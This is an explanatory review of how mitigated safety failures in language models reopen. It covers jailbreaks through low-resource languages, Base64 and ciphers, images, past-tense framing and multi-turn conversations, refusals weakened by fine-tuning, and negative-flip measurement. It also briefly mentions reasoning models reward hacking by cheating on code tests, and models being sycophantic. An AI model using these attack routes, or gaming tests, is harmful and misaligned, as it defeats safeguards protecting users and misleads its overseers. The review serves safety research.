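# Reopening of previously mitigated AI safety failures in newer models

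## What does it mean for a fixed safety failure to reopen?

A safety failure in an AI language model is a harmful behaviour that the developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or tampering with a programming test to pass it. Developers and outside researchers measure how often such failures occur, use training or filters to reduce them, and publish the lower rates. Some failures reported as handled have since reopened, meaning that they returned in the next version of a model, after further training of the same model, or when someone put an old request in a form that nobody had tried.

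### How developers train a model, and then train the next one

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (chunks of words) based on the tokens so far, and it produces a whole answer by repeating this step (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers or more, and training adjusts those numbers.

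The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. During pre-training, developers train the model on a huge amount of text over weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a later addition, suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It is one way to produce reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied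 with the results.

A model's refusal to help with a harmful request is a learned tendency rather than a rule written in code, and the model usually remains able to give the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, mentions a "helpful-only" version that existed during training and had no safeguards. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release.) Developers also add protections outside the model's weights, including a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's conversation begins, and separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

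When a developer builds a new version on a new base model, the refusal examples, reward scheme and tests can carry over, but the trained behaviour existed only in the old weights. The developer has to train it in again, on a different base and alongside new data and methods, and it may come out differently. Work on image classifiers suggests how large the difference can be. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of one network trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Unless the training enforces it, they wrote, "a new model is typically not 'close' to an old one".

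Smaller updates often skip pre-training and fine-tune the existing model further. The old fix is still present when this training starts, but the training may weaken or remove it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an update included new pre-training, because developers publish little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced models.

### What has to be shown

A failure is mitigated when a developer or researcher has reduced its measured rate to a level reported as acceptable. This is a weaker claim than "solved" because the rate depends on the prompts used and on who or what judged the answers. A mitigated failure reopens when it returns, either in the same form or through a new route. A regression is a worse result for a newer model than for an older one on a comparable test. Reopening and regression can occur together or separately. A new model can do worse on a problem that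 nobody had fixed, and a failure can reopen through a route that the standard tests don't cover, leaving all the scores steady.

A failure can be called reopened only if there is evidence that someone had reduced it first. Otherwise, a bad result may just be an old problem that never went away. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse) against four generations of Google's Gemma models. For cybercrime requests, the attack success rate, the share of attacks that drew an answer the judge considered harmful, averaged 70.4% on Gemma 1, 47.2% on Gemma 2 and 83.3% on Gemma 3. The lower Gemma 2 average does not establish that the problem was under control. It combines three runs of the search that differed only in their random seed and had success rates of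 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%, so one run was worse than the Gemma 1 average. A failure rate near one half would hardly count as mitigated anyway, so Gemma 3's result belongs with failures that were never reduced.

The earlier and later measurements must also use comparable prompts, judges and settings, because a change in the test can look like a change in the model. The first version of Mitra's study counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The revision of November 2026 counts it only if the answer is also harmful. The attack success rate is 45.5% for Gemma 2 under the old rule and 33.7% for Gemma 3 under the new one, so comparing those two numbers would suggest that Gemma had become safer. But when the same rule is applied to both models, the rate rises from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, from 45.5% to 68.7% under the old rule and from 19.0% to 33.7% under the new one.

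Scores in developers' own documents can also be hard to compare over time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had a harmless response rate (the share of harmful requests to which a model gives no harmful help) of 98.51% on claude.ai, its consumer service. In September, when the model was no longer the newest, Anthropic reported a rate of 99.54% on the same service, which cut the reported failure rate by about two thirds. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of the evaluation, and the claude.ai system prompt changes separately, so it is unclear from the two figures how much of the gain was real. Comparisons within one system card are more reliable because Anthropic lists the updated scores of older models beside those of the new one.

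An apparent regression may also be noise. A model may answer the same prompt differently when asked again, and scores on a test with few prompts or conversations can change a lot by chance. Anthropic's June tests included long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Anthropic judged 58% of Fable 5's conversations appropriate throughout, with a margin of 14 points either way, against 70% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, with a margin of 13. Anthropic called this a regression, but the two ranges overlap across more than half their width, so the scores alone are not enough to support the claim. Some support comes from the company's policy experts, who read transcripts from Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5 that scored 54%, and found its handling slightly weaker overall than its predecessor's.

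### Four routes back

Sometimes a new version does worse than the old one on the same test. Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 94.67% (±0.73) for Fable 5.1, against 96.94% (±0.21) for Fable 5, on single harmful requests in seven languages without a system prompt. The ranges do not overlap, so this is a regression.

It is harder to say whether this is also a reopening. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with another recent model, Claude Opus 5, and traced most of the shortfall to questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In June, Anthropic had addressed such advice by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt, leaving the matching change in training for future releases. With the system prompt in place, Fable 5.1 scores 99.53% and Fable 5 scores 99.54%. For drug advice at least, the fix seems to have held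 where Anthropic had applied it, and the model without the system prompt had never received it. Regressions in general are not rare. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, and the violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four.

A failure can also come back through a new kind of input while the model keeps passing the old test. GPT-4 refused harmful requests in English but answered many of the same requests in Zulu. In such cases, the original mitigation was narrower than it had looked. The relevant comparison uses the same requests and the same judge, and changes only the form of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting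 it into smaller steps.

Later training can undo a model's safety fix. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers can weaken its refusals. The person fine-tuning the model is often a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights, and may never test its safety afterwards.

The remaining possibility is that a new training method recreates the failure, which can happen without erasing an old fix. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing the intended task. It was familiar from earlier reinforcement learning, and it reappeared when reasoning models learned to cheat on the tests that graded their code. The new method rewarded whatever passed the tests, which restored the original incentive to cheat.

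The routes can combine, and an outsider who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell them apart. A new version that scores worse may have had weaker refusal training, or the same refusal training followed by longer training on something else.

### Negative flips

A model's overall score can rise while particular failures return. Software engineers have long used "regression" for anything that gets worse after an update, and Yan and colleagues proposed a way to count regressions in machine learning. They count negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips.

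In a safety test, a response counts as right if it is safe. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful prompts on two versions of a model. The old version handles 950 safely and the new one 960.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new version handles 30 prompts that its predecessor failed and fails 20 that its predecessor handled, for a net gain of ten prompts, or one percentage point. Those 20 prompts give a negative flip rate of 2% and account for half of the new version's 40 failures. If they all concern one subject, a mitigated failure may have reopened there even though the overall score rose.

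Total scores alone cannot show how many prompts the old version passed and the new version fails, which are called negative flips. If the old version passes 950 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 960, there could be anywhere from zero to 40 negative flips. With zero, the new version fixes ten old failures and breaks nothing. With 40, it fixes all 50 old failures, and all of its own failures are new. The improvement could also be due to chance. For example, 30 fixes and 20 negative flips would produce the same gain, but if flips in the two directions were equally likely, a split of 50 flips at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

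*MUSCLE* (2024) documented negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, in updates within several language model families. It found more of them when the update improved performance less. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test marks as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flips" for inputs on which the old model withstood an attack and the new one does not.

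Sheng and Lu divide the number of negative flips by the cases the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide it by all cases. The choice hardly matters in the worked example (20 of 950 is 2.1%), but it matters a great deal when the old model was poor. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on 812 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. The newer model avoided compromise on 310 combinations where the older one had been compromised, and was compromised on five where the older one had not been. Both models were compromised at least once on another 388. The older model had therefore avoided compromise on only 114 combinations, so the five negative flips are 0.6% of the whole test but 4.4% of those 114. By either measure, this was a large improvement with few reversals. Claude Opus 4.8 did similarly well against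 Opus 4.6, with 227 combinations improving and seven getting worse.

Some apparent changes between model versions are due to chance. To separate these from lasting changes, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 exam questions to Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in economics, law and psychology. When Cacioli compared only one answer per question, 329 questions appeared to have changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably, and the comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions that had. A safety test that tries each prompt once can likewise report a change that is due to chance or miss a reliable one.

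Developers can train against negative flips directly. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalises a new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right. On a standard image test, the method cut the negative flip rate between two training runs of the same network from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

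## Do rare languages and encodings still get past refusals?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. By October, four groups of researchers had found that they could get GPT-4 to answer many of the requests it normally refused by rewriting them in a rare language or a code.

### The findings of 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. A reply was a bypass if GPT-4 engaged with the request, a rejection if it refused, and unclear if it was nonsense or contained neither harmful help nor a refusal. These are the results for English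 and six of the other languages:

| Language | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Mandarin | 2.69% | 95.96% | 1.35% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |

Only five of the 520 requests got through in English, so the failure counts as mitigated in that language, but 276 got through in Zulu.

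The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani produced a bypass. It is higher than any figure in the table because it covers an attacker who can try all four languages. All four are low-resource, meaning that little text in them is available for training. The same measure gave 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text, including Thai and Hebrew, and 11% for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

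Google Translate may have garbled some of these requests. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used human translators to build MultiJail, which contains 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. Most of the prompts come from Anthropic's published records of people trying to get harmful answers from a model. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to a later review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*.

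Encodings, which rewrite a text in another form that a capable model can still read, had a similar effect. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused a request in plain English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64. GPT-4 responded to Base64 requests with instructions for making controlled substances, among other things. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, used a framework called CipherChat to hold whole conversations with GPT-4 in ciphers. Their prompts also contained sample exchanges. Unsafe answers became rarer when the researchers removed the harmful samples, and rarer still when they replaced them with harmless ones. Part of CipherChat's effect therefore came from the samples and would probably have occurred to some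 degree without a cipher.

Base64 alone stopped working on GPT-4 almost immediately. Yong and colleagues tried it on the June 2023 version, and only one of the 520 requests got through. They suggested that GPT-4 might have acquired safeguards against known attacks, and Wei and colleagues had sent their preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. Requests in Zulu still got past GPT-4's refusals.

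### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues traced these failures to a difference between two stages of training. Pre-training teaches a model to read many unusual forms of text, including some Zulu and some Base64, while safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model can therefore follow instructions written in unusual forms, but it may not refuse harmful ones. They called this mismatched generalisation and distinguished it from competing objectives, the mechanism behind role-play and similar tricks. In those attacks, the attacker words a request so that refusing it would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, which covered harms the developers had already tried to address.

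If this explanation is right, getting better at reading rare languages and encodings can make a model easier to attack. A model that cannot read a cipher cannot answer a request written in it, however weak its refusals are. When Yuan and colleagues tried CipherChat on models other than OpenAI's chat models, only Claude 2 could converse in ASCII, which represents each character as a number. None could converse in the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet.

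The Hmong figures also support this. GPT-4 gave a clear reply to only about a third of the Hmong requests, but 86% of those replies were bypasses, compared with 76% in Zulu. Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the table mainly because GPT-4 was worse at Hmong. A later model that was better at Hmong but had the same refusal behavior could have had a bypass rate far above 29%.

A developer could repeat every step of its old safety training on a new base model and still see a failure reopen, because the new model can read a language or encoding that the old one could not. Wei and colleagues warned that scaling models might widen this gap between capabilities and safety training unless developers extended the training to match. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

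### What happens inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, its internal state might not distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it might do so without producing a refusal. The model's response alone doesn't show which happened. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to tell the two cases apart in Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

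In tests across 23 languages, the models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused the most, at 70.3%, and Qwen the least, at 28.8%.

They then looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Using only high-resource languages, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference. This gives a direction, v, that points from harmless towards harmless prompts' opposite, the harmful ones. A new prompt x with activations h(x) gets a harmfulness score of

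s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is higher the further the activations lie in that direction. The direction also affects behaviour. When they removed it from the activations, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

In low-resource languages such as Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most languages tested, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals.

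This suggests a fairly easy repair. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They then strengthened the direction for prompts classified as harmful and removed it for the rest. The difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. However, the threshold depends on one model's activations, so a developer would presumably have to set it again for each new model.

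The study tested only three small models, all from 2024. The models still did not refuse some prompts after the researchers added the direction, so a low score cannot fully explain the missing refusals. The judge checked only for refusals, and a reply that does not refuse may still be too confused to be useful.

### The 2023 test on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses. The team came from Scale AI, a data company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. They judged 24.5% of responses unsafe in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the others (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The table shows the difference for each model in percentage points, where a positive number means the model was less safe in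 the low-resource languages.

| Developer | Gap between low-resource and high-resource languages |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: −0.2; o4-mini: −0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: −0.3; Claude Sonnet 4.5: +0.04 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: +2.8; Gemma 2 9B: +0.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: −0.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: −1.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3: −1.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4: −1.1; Llama 3.1 8B: +17.4 |
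| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: +8.8 |
| LG | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B: +9.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within one point. Their results support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gemini 3 Pro has a larger gap. Two of the three large gaps belong to small models from 2024, which fits the results of Aziz and colleagues. The third belongs to Mistral Large 3, which is neither small nor old, so growth in model size alone did not close this route.

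A model with no gap between languages may still be unsafe in all of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the absolute rates. The researchers ran MultiJail on 61 configurations, each a model at a particular randomness setting. They gave every configuration each prompt ten times and used GPT-5.2 to judge the 1.9 million responses. Across all ten languages, the attack success rate was 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude configurations, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, close to 3% for all of DeepSeek's, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini, and 5.3% to 28.1% for xAI's Grok.

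English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. Together, the Grok configurations had an attack success rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor understanding of Bengali does not seem to explain the difference, because correcting for replies that showed incomprehension changed Grok's rates by less than one point. Here, using a low-resource language no longer helped attackers get around refusals, but mostly because the refusals in English were so weak.

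GPT and Claude models still tended to be less safe outside English, which seems to conflict with the near-zero gaps in the replication. The two studies used different models, and Zhang and colleagues included older, smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. With failure rates this low, a model can also be relatively less safe in Javanese even if the gap is only a percentage point or two.

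An overall rate can also hide particular requests that remain easier to get answered in one language. To find them, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty terms are β for the prompt in English, γ for the language in general, and τ for any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. After allowing for the general difficulty of the language, 44% of the prompts compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and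 weapons had some of the largest values of τ.

Their results also seem to include a regression. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest attack success rate of any Claude configuration, 2.3%, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 4.4%, with the same randomness setting, prompts and judge. Both rates are low, and MultiJail is an imperfect test, so the comparison calls for some caution. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the test's 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. One of these changed a request about drugging a drink into a request about stealing a drink.

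Newer models seem to resist harmful requests in Zulu better than GPT-4 did, but the evidence comes from few prompts. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated MultiJail into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and kept the 47 prompts with the best translations. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had answered more than half of the AdvBench requests in Zulu. The two sets of prompts differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

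### Where the newer studies disagree

MultiJail does not include Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* about crimes in a Nigerian setting, including online fraud, home-made guns and tampering with electricity meters. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Each request appeared in English and Hausa and in four time frames (present, past, future and a mixture), and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers.

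GPT-5.1 answered safely 45.4% of the time in English and 30.8% in Hausa, a drop of 14.6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 37.1% in English to 44.6% in Hausa, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed (25.4% and 27.9%). Each figure is based on 240 answers. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent suggests that GPT-5.1's true drop is probably between 6 and 23 points. The true change for Opus 4.5 could range from a loss of one point to a gain of 16, so it may be no safer in Hausa than in English.

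The paper's count of individual reversals does not fit these rates. Said and Sani report 18 cases in which GPT-5.1 was safe in English and unsafe in Hausa. But its safe answers fell from about 109 in English to 74 in Hausa, which requires at least 35 such cases.

GPT-5.1's drop in safety from English to Hausa was largest for requests in the present tense, the plainest form in the study. It handled 61.7% of these safely in English and 30.0% in Hausa. For requests in the past tense, it handled only 16.7% safely in English and 15.0% in Hausa. Across all three models, presenting a request as a question about the past raised the attack success rate from 60.0% to 84.4%, a larger effect than switching languages had.

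One recent OpenAI model had no language gap on MultiJail and another had a large one in Hausa, although both studies included plain requests. The subject matter is a likely reason for the difference. GPT-5.1 already failed on more than a third of the plain English requests about Nigerian crimes, which is too many to call the failure mitigated. If a model only just refuses a request in English, a small effect from switching languages may be enough to make it comply. The age of the test may also matter. MultiJail has been public since 2023, and Said and Sani, whose own requests were new, suspect that developers have used published attacks to train newer models.

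*The effect of language also depends on whether the request is disguised.* The main part of Lee and colleagues' study uses 1,235 tasks on weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets, most of them wrapped in tricks such as role-play. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much serious harm they would enable. Across 14 models, the score was about 10 points lower (safer) in Korean than in English. When they cut each task down to a direct request of one or two sentences, the average difference almost disappeared. Five closed models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while five open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points.

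Their explanation is that people had refined the tricks in English, mostly against American models, and that translation spoils the wording a trick depends on, whereas a direct request doesn't depend on such wording. They also found that models refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so part of the apparent safety is indiscriminate caution. Four of the five open models had shown no low-resource gap on MultiJail, another sign that good results on that test do not carry over to every subject.

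Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, found a similar effect in Mexican Spanish, which is not a rare language. They had 363 disguised requests translated by hand and tested each one as text alone and with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

| Model | English, text | Spanish, text | English, with image | Spanish, with image |
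|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% | 31.9% | 34.8% |

Role-play and similar verbal tricks were much less effective in Spanish, while attacks that relied on an explicitly harmful image were somewhat more effective. Each language had its own panel of raters, so more lenient Spanish-speaking raters could explain a fall across all attacks, but not easily changes in opposite directions. Claude was about equally safe in both languages, and Qwen Omni replaced Mistral's Pixtral Large as the least safe model in Spanish.

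Multi-turn conversations are a stronger attack than translation, and they work in English too. When Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 such conversations, they got harmful answers between 52.7% and 83.6% of the time in English, depending on the model, and between 41.8% and 70.9% in Swahili. They then asked native speakers to improve the translations and adapt to the model's replies. The success rate rose from 49% to 62% in Zulu and from 73% to 88% in English. They concluded that translation quality was the critical factor, but English needed no translation, so the freedom to adapt probably accounts for much of the gain in the other languages as well.

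*The judges* also differ between studies. Said and Sani checked their Gemini judge against GPT-4o. The Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. The Korean study's judges matched human ratings less often on Korean answers than on English ones. Even within one study, a comparison between languages is fair only if the judge is equally accurate in both.

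How much a developer trained on a language probably explains much of the remaining variation. The most direct evidence comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages by comparing the probabilities they gave to an agreeable reply and to one that disagreed or refused. All six were more sycophantic in languages almost absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 points for Sarvam-M, a model built with Indian languages in mind. Yet in the study's low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic than in high-resource languages. Training had removed the increase only in the languages it covered,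 as mismatched generalisation would predict. The topic made little difference. Qwen 2.5's increase, for example, was 18.2 points on neutral subjects and 19.8 on dangerous ones. However, sycophancy is a different behaviour from answering harmful requests, and all six models are fairly small.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that the multilingual safety gap persists. It does in small open models, but the highest jailbreak rates they cite are for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, prompts that mixed several languages succeeded 40.34% of the time on GPT-4.

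By late 2025, translating a plain request into one of MultiJail's languages no longer got it past the refusals of the main OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also failed on DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 in that test, though the Korean results show that open models can still be weaker outside English on other subjects. Gemini 3 Pro still had a small gap, and translation still worked on Mistral Large 3 and several small open models. Requests in Hausa got past GPT-5.1's refusals, at least for the local crimes that Said and Sani chose, but apparently not past Claude Opus 4.5's. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones could be better or worse.

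### Encodings since 2023

The best recent evidence on simple encodings comes from a developer, Anthropic, which tested static attacks, meaning attacks that do not change in response to the model's answers. Those that used obfuscation succeeded 0.17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time against Fable 5. Together with the Base64 result on GPT-4, this suggests that developers can block attacks that use encodings they know about.

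Combinations of techniques are harder to rule out. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques which fail individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. It presents its compound attacks as evidence for mismatched generalisation. This is plausible because a developer can train against ten known techniques without covering every combination.

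Lee and colleagues found individual cases of this kind. Mistral Large 3 refused a harmful request hidden in computer code when the text was in English, but when the text was in Korean, it treated the request as a debugging task and complied. It also avoided the subject when the names of Korean criminal groups appeared in Korean script, but did not react when they appeared in the Latin alphabet. These are single examples chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they show that such failures occur but not how often. The writers of the disguised tasks could also use encoded text, but the comparison with direct requests removed all their tactics at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of encoding.

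Images give an attacker another way to change the form of a request, because many models can now read text in a picture. Ford and colleagues used the same 363 scenarios as an earlier study of the previous generation of models, so the two sets of results can be compared. In English, the attack success rate for OpenAI's models fell only slightly, from 19.2% for GPT-4o to about 18.2% for GPT-5. Ford and colleagues report a larger fall, to 14.7%, but their GPT-5 figure includes the lower Spanish rates, while the GPT-4o figure covers English only.

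That small change combines two large ones in opposite directions. The English rate fell from 30.1% to 17.7% for text alone but rose from 8.4% to 18.6% for requests with an image. Anthropic's models changed in the same directions, from 14.3% to 11.6% for text and from 7.0% to 10.9% with an image. The ratings come from two separate rounds, so some of the difference may be due to the raters. Only 89 of the 363 image versions hid text inside the picture. Even so, OpenAI's apparent regression is large enough to suggest that gains on written requests did not extend to requests with images.

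Simple, fixed encodings therefore no longer get past refusals in recent Claude models, and Base64 alone has not worked on GPT-4 since June 2023. These results don't show whether such encodings still work on Gemini, Grok or the open models. Combined disguises and images are still more likely to get an old request through.

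## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning changes the model, whereas translating a request into Zulu got it past GPT-4's refusals with the model unchanged. Businesses fine-tune finished models for their own work, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. Their training examples usually contain nothing harmful, but the tuned model may still answer harmful requests that the original refused.

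### The experiment of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. Their data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama 2 they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. They made one pass through each dataset.

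Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
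| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training.

This is a reopening because the developers had already reduced the failure, to below 1% in Llama 2's case, and the later measurement used the same requests, judge and system prompt. A customer who only wanted a better assistant would have accidentally undone part of the developer's fix. The failure returns only in the customer's copy of the model, and the customer would see no sign of it in the training data.

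Deliberate attacks weakened refusals more than harmless fine-tuning did. Ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to 88.8%. Ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model that it was a completely obedient assistant, raised it to 87.3%. The original model had given no harmful answers when a system prompt assigned it that role, so fine-tuning also reopened a role-play jailbreak that the model had previously resisted.

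The damage from harmless data depended on the training settings. Llama 2 generally lost more of its refusals when Qi and colleagues used smaller batches of examples or a higher learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger. Extra passes through the data did not always weaken refusals further. In both models, refusals weakened more on some subjects, including malware and fraud, than on others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might make it less willing to refuse. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

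### What the training rewards

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe the problem formally. An aligned model (here, one trained to refuse harmful requests) has weights θ and gives answer y to request x with probability π_θ(y | x). Someone fine-tunes it on a dataset D that contains no harmful content and no refusals. The training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −mean of log π_θ(y | x) over all pairs (x, y) in D.

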